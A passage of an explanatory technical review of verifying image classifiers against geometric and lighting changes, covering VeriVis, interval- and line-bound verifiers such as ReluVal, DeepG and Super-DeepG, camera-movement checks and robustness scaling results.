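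This supports the VeriVis group's case for trying many settings, but it doesn't show that a tester needs to try all of them. The grid's angles were 2 degrees apart, so only three of them fall within the VeriVis rotation range. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared the same 775-point grid with a 7,500-point grid in some experiments, and the finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly. A coarse grid can therefore find most of the images that fail over a wide range. The main reason to try every distinct image is to prove that the remaining photographs have no failures.

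### Retraining on the violations

Pei and colleagues next tested whether the violations could help repair a network. They retrained VGG-16 on altered images that had changed its prediction, then counted violations again on ten photographs under average smoothing, brightness changes and translation.

One experiment trained the network on altered versions of the same ten photographs, and the other used training images from different photographs. The second is a fairer test because the network cannot memorise the right answers. The largest reduction in that test was 60.2 per cent.

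A reduction of that size still leaves about 40 per cent of the violations. If VGG-16 began with 39 brightness violations on a photograph, it would end with about 16, and the photograph would still not count as verified. The group did not report how many photographs reached zero violations or whether retraining made the network less accurate on ordinary images.

That second omission matters because Engstrom and colleagues found that adding random rotations and shifts to ImageNet training cut accuracy on unaltered images from 76 to 66 per cent and raised accuracy against the grid by only about 1.5 percentage points. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised grid accuracy from 31 to 53 per cent with no loss on unaltered images, though training took about six times as long. Adding a majority vote over several randomly altered copies of each input raised grid accuracy to 56 per cent.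 These results suggest that retraining on failures, as the VeriVis group did, works better than adding random changes.

### Combined changes, fog and transfer

Real images often change in several ways at once. Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on images that combined average smoothing, brightness changes and translation, and found more violations than the product of the counts for each change alone. They concluded that combining changes creates new failures.

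The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. In the main results, MobileNet averaged 23.2 violations for brightness and 61 for translation, which multiply to about 1,400 out of 80,000 possible pairs. But if a brightness change that alters the label on its own also does so after any shift, and the same holds for shifts, about 20,000 pairs would fail without any new kind of failure. A better test would count the pairs that fail even though neither change alters the label on its own.

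The group also imitated fog by blurring a picture of fog by different amounts and laying it over each image. They found hundreds of violations across MobileNet, Google's service and Dave-orig. MobileNet's answer for one photograph changed from "cougar" to "elephant", and Dave-orig went straight where it had turned right before. Google's top tag for another image changed from "honeycomb" to "invertebrate", which might be correct if the picture contained bees. VeriVis tried every blur setting, but only for this simple imitation of fog, so passing the test would not prove that a system is safe in real fog.

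Finally, the group took the altered images that caused errors in one ImageNet network and tested them on others. Pei and colleagues report that "a large fraction" also caused errors in the second network, but they show the rates only as shades of colour in a chart. They concluded that combining several networks into an ensemble would probably not fix these errors, and noted that the commercial services, which they expected to use ensembles, also failed. They did not test an ensemble directly. An ensemble could still correct errors that only a minority of its networks make, and some of the shared errors may have come from photographs that are hard for every network.

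## Later proofs and tests of the same image changes

In their 2019 overview, Pei and colleagues named several limits of their own tools. VeriVis, like every other verifier then, gives a guarantee for only one image at a time, and they wanted future tools to cover whole distributions of images. It also handles only simple changes. VeriVis can brighten a photograph by every possible amount because brightening is a formula with one parameter, but no such formula turns a summer street into the same street in winter. A generative network could create the winter image, but a check would then cover only the winter images that the network can produce.

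Some finite sets of images are also too large to list, such as the 2⁷⁸⁴ one-step brightness changes to a handwritten digit. Other systems take measurements instead of images. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, receives the distance, speed and approach angle of another aircraft, which can be any real numbers within their ranges.

### Bounding the output

For such cases, the group switched from running the network on individual inputs to analyzing ranges of inputs. ReluVal takes a range for each input, such as a pixel value between 99 and 101, and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could reach, layer by layer up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no input in the range can change the answer.

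However, the intervals tend to grow too wide. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which one neuron computes 2*x*, another computes −*x*, and the output is their sum. When *x* lies between 0 and 1, so does the output. But interval arithmetic gives the first neuron a range of 0 to 2 and the second a range of −1 to 0, which add up to a range of −1 to 2. To reach either extreme, *x* would have to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

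ReluVal keeps the formulas 2*x* and −*x* for as long as it can and adds them to get *x*, which gives the exact range. It also splits the input range into pieces, which narrows the computed range even without the formulas. Splitting the input range from 0 to 1 in half would give a computed range of −0.5 to 1.5, and a hundred pieces would give −0.01 to 1.01.

If the input *z* to a ReLU neuron could be negative or positive, the output is sometimes zero and sometimes *z*. ReluVal then replaces the formula with a plain interval, while Neurify encloses the output between two parallel lines. For *z* between −1 and 1, the lines are *z*/2 and (*z* + 1)/2, so the bounds still depend on *z*. If the bounds are too loose, Neurify picks a neuron and treats its negative and positive cases separately.

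Pei and colleagues report that Neurify is over 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. But their white-box tools could not handle batch normalization, a rescaling step used by four of the six ImageNet classifiers in the VeriVis tests.

Jana and Shiqi Wang, who had led the work on ReluVal and Neurify, later co-wrote β-CROWN (2021), which combines fast bounds with splitting neurons into cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues, citing the 2023 competition report, write in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) that α,β-CROWN has dominated recent editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools.

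### Bounding every rotation

Intervals suit pixels that change independently, but in a rotation the angle determines every pixel's value. If a verifier records only each pixel's lowest and highest values between 0 and 10 degrees, it must also consider images that no rotation produces, such as one that combines a pixel's value at 2 degrees with its neighbour's value at 9 degrees. The proof fails if the network might mislabel any of these images, even if it labels every rotated image correctly.

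In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It covers bilinear interpolation, the blending of neighbouring pixels that the VeriVis list leaves out. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at some sample angles and fit a line that lies below all of them, as closely as possible on average.
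2. Use a limit on how fast the value can change with the angle to work out how far the line could rise above the true value between the samples.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In the paper's example, one pixel of a handwritten digit has a value of 0.98 at an angle of 0.1 radians, 0.97 at 0.2, 0.92 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. Near zero, this line is above 1, the highest value a pixel can have, so it can't be a correct lower bound there. The second step gives a largest error of 0.08. DeepG lowers the line by this error plus a tolerance of 0.02, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ.

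The same procedure gives an upper line. A verifier called DeepPoly then carries the lines through the network, much as Neurify does. DeepG splits a wide range of angles into short pieces and certifies each one separately.

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with 45,216 neurons. For rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8 per cent of the images that the network labelled correctly, compared with 28.4 per cent for plain intervals. Trying 100 random rotations of each image produced errors on another 10.8 per cent. These percentages fit 65 certified images and 8 failures out of 74, leaving one undecided.

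DeepG also worked on two larger CIFAR-10 networks for rotations of up to 2 degrees, the range that VeriVis used. It certified 91.1 per cent of images for a network with 312,000 neurons and 82.2 per cent for one with 558,000, though the second labelled only 40.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Checking an image took about 9 minutes on the first network and 28 minutes on the second.

The results depend heavily on how the network is trained. For handwritten digits shifted by up to two pixels, DeepG certified 12 per cent of images on an ordinary network and 77 per cent on one trained with both shifted and adversarial digits, even though the two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered digits.

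Balunović and colleagues call the VeriVis setting "much more restricted" because it produces a finite number of images, which can be checked by brute force, while their own set is uncountable. The difference exists because DeepG doesn't round pixel values, and it matters less than it seems for small images. By the estimate used earlier for a 224-pixel photograph, a 32-pixel one produces roughly 26,000 distinct blended images when rotated between −2 and 2 degrees. Running them all would take under three minutes even at the speed VeriVis reached on VGG-19, so a longer list of images could have covered this case too.

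Rounding also creates a small gap in DeepG's guarantee. Storing a rotated image can change each pixel value by up to half a brightness level, which may put the value just outside DeepG's bounds. A proof about stored images would need slightly wider bounds.

### Faster proofs on small networks

Later methods have made these bounds tighter or quicker to compute. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced each line with several joined segments, which follow the changing pixel value more closely. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, kept the straight lines in *Certified geometric robustness* but calculated them for all pixels at once on a graphics card. They showed that the best line always touches at least one of the sample points, so their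 method, Super-DeepG, tries each point in turn and gets the slope from a direct formula, whereas DeepG runs an optimisation program for every pixel.

On the 45,216-neuron CIFAR-10 network, Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and DeepG took about 40 minutes. Both certified 65 of 100 images. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics card.

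The table gives Super-DeepG's results on the first 100 test images of three collections. TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-label version of ImageNet. An image counts as certified only if the network also labels it correctly.

| Images | Change | Correct when unaltered | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Rotation, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
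| CIFAR-10 | Scale, ±1% | 79% | 75% | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shear, ±2% | 72% | 69% | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation, ±5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet | Scale, ±2% | 59% | 36% | 4.34 |
| TinyImageNet | Shear, ±2% | 59% | 48% | 3.16 |

The digit and CIFAR-10 networks had adversarial training, which makes certification easier. The TinyImageNet network had no special training for geometric changes, and Super-DeepG certified fewer than a third of its correct answers under rotation. We can't tell how many of the 41 images it did not certify would change label and how many just had bounds too loose for a proof.

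Training a network specifically for certification makes its answers easier to certify, but it can greatly reduce its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also tested a TinyImageNet network built to suit FGV, an older and faster tool. Super-DeepG certified about half of that network's correct answers for the same rotations, but the network labelled only 26 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

### When the camera moves

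Turning a camera sideways or tilting it upwards changes the perspective of the picture, which none of the twelve VeriVis transformations can fully reproduce. Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence, extended the method of Batten and colleagues to this case for flat surfaces such as road signs and runways. A formula called a homography maps each point in one view of a flat surface to the matching point in another. Their verifier computes the homography for a range of camera positions and bounds each pixel's value over that range. It assumes that nothing blocks the view.

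They ran the verifier on 100 images from each of three collections. For sideways camera turns of up to 5 degrees, it certified 25 per cent of the handwritten digits, 7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs and none of the traffic signs. It certified no traffic signs under the other five camera movements either.

The sign classifier may still be robust on some images. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign checks, out of 600 if every image went through all six movements. When it did find a counterexample, that could be an image inside the bounds that no camera movement would produce. The rates for digits fall quickly as the angle grows, from 76 per cent at 1 degree to zero at 10 degrees, and Durand and colleagues say that verifiers usually deal with this by splitting the range. Their figures for wide angles are probably lower than the networks' true robustness.

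They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. The verifier certified 16 per cent of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. Nobody had trained this classifier to be robust, so its low rates are weak evidence of what a classifier trained for robustness could achieve.

VeriVis could in principle handle some of these movements. The *m*²⁴ growth rate for projective transformations applies when all their parameters vary freely. If only the sideways angle varies, each pixel follows a single path across the image, and the list stays short enough to try.

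These checks each cover one picture, but a steering network acts on a stream of pictures, and each action changes the next one. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) studies this loop in three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum and controlling a two-link arm. The method divides the picture into moving parts, such as the cart and the pole, and uses DeepG to bound how each part looks over a range of positions. It then bounds the controller's action, calculates which positions could follow, and repeats this for the next step.

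The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding one picture took 4 to 26 seconds. The output is a region containing every position the system could reach, which becomes looser with each step. A version for driving could show whether a car stays in its lane, which matters more than whether its steering angle changes on one frame. But the method needs an exact model of the scene and its physics, so Estornell and colleagues consider it best suited to simulators.

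### What lists and bounds can each cover

VeriVis needs no access to the weights, and it runs the deployed system itself, so its results reflect any rounding errors in the system's arithmetic. White-box verifiers usually treat the network's calculations as exact, so a certificate with a very small margin could be wrong in practice. If the list is complete, VeriVis either verifies each image or finds a real violation.

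Bounds don't always settle whether an image change can cause an error. When DeepG combined small changes of scale, rotation, contrast and brightness on CIFAR-10, it certified 54.4 per cent of the correctly labelled images. Random combinations of these changes caused errors on another 3.8 per cent, leaving 41.8 per cent undecided.

Still, listing every possible image could not cover that many parameters at once. For a 224-pixel photograph, combining VeriVis's 95,496 rotations with its 200 brightness changes gives about 19 million images, which VGG-19 would take roughly 31 hours to process. Adding the 32,512 contrast settings would increase the time to more than a century.

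Certificates that are both exact and certain have mostly been limited to small images. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, tested much larger systems, including ResNet-152 and vision transformers on ImageNet. Their method, H²V, replaces several parameters with one, the position along a curve that fills the whole space of settings. It then searches along the curve for the worst case, using an estimate of how quickly the result can change. If that estimate is wrong, H²V can miss a failure. Zhang and colleagues identified conditions under which this cannot happen and found no wrong verdicts on a large set of benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues still rule it out for their purposes because it does not always guarantee a correct result.

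Randomized smoothing also scales well. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it will still win after any change to the image below a certain size. The margin comes from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the vote, not the original classifier. Jana co-wrote one of the early papers on this approach in 2018, and Batten and colleagues note that other researchers have since applied it to geometric changes.

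### Tests of newer image models

The ImageNet classifiers that VeriVis tested learned from about 1.2 million photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models with training sets of about 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models learned from labelled photographs, some from unlabelled ones, and a third group used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, similar internal representations.

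The tests were black-box, like those of VeriVis. They included random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, and altered objects from the COCO photo collection. They also included ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and lighting changes.

Zimmerli and colleagues found that robustness rose with the logarithm of both training data and model size, so each tenfold increase gives about the same improvement. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images is a factor of about 18,000, or only a little over four tenfold increases. Newer models are therefore likely to be more robust than those of 2017 to fog, blur and lighting changes, but adding data alone is a slow way to remove the remaining failures.

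Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use a contrastively trained network to process the image. If that network is unstable, their answers could be too, though the language part might correct some errors and add others.

These results are less informative about small rotations and shifts, because none of the six kinds of test isolates them. They also don't guarantee a model's behavior on any particular photograph. ImageNet-C applies each change at only five fixed strengths, so a model could pass at all five and still fail at a strength in between.
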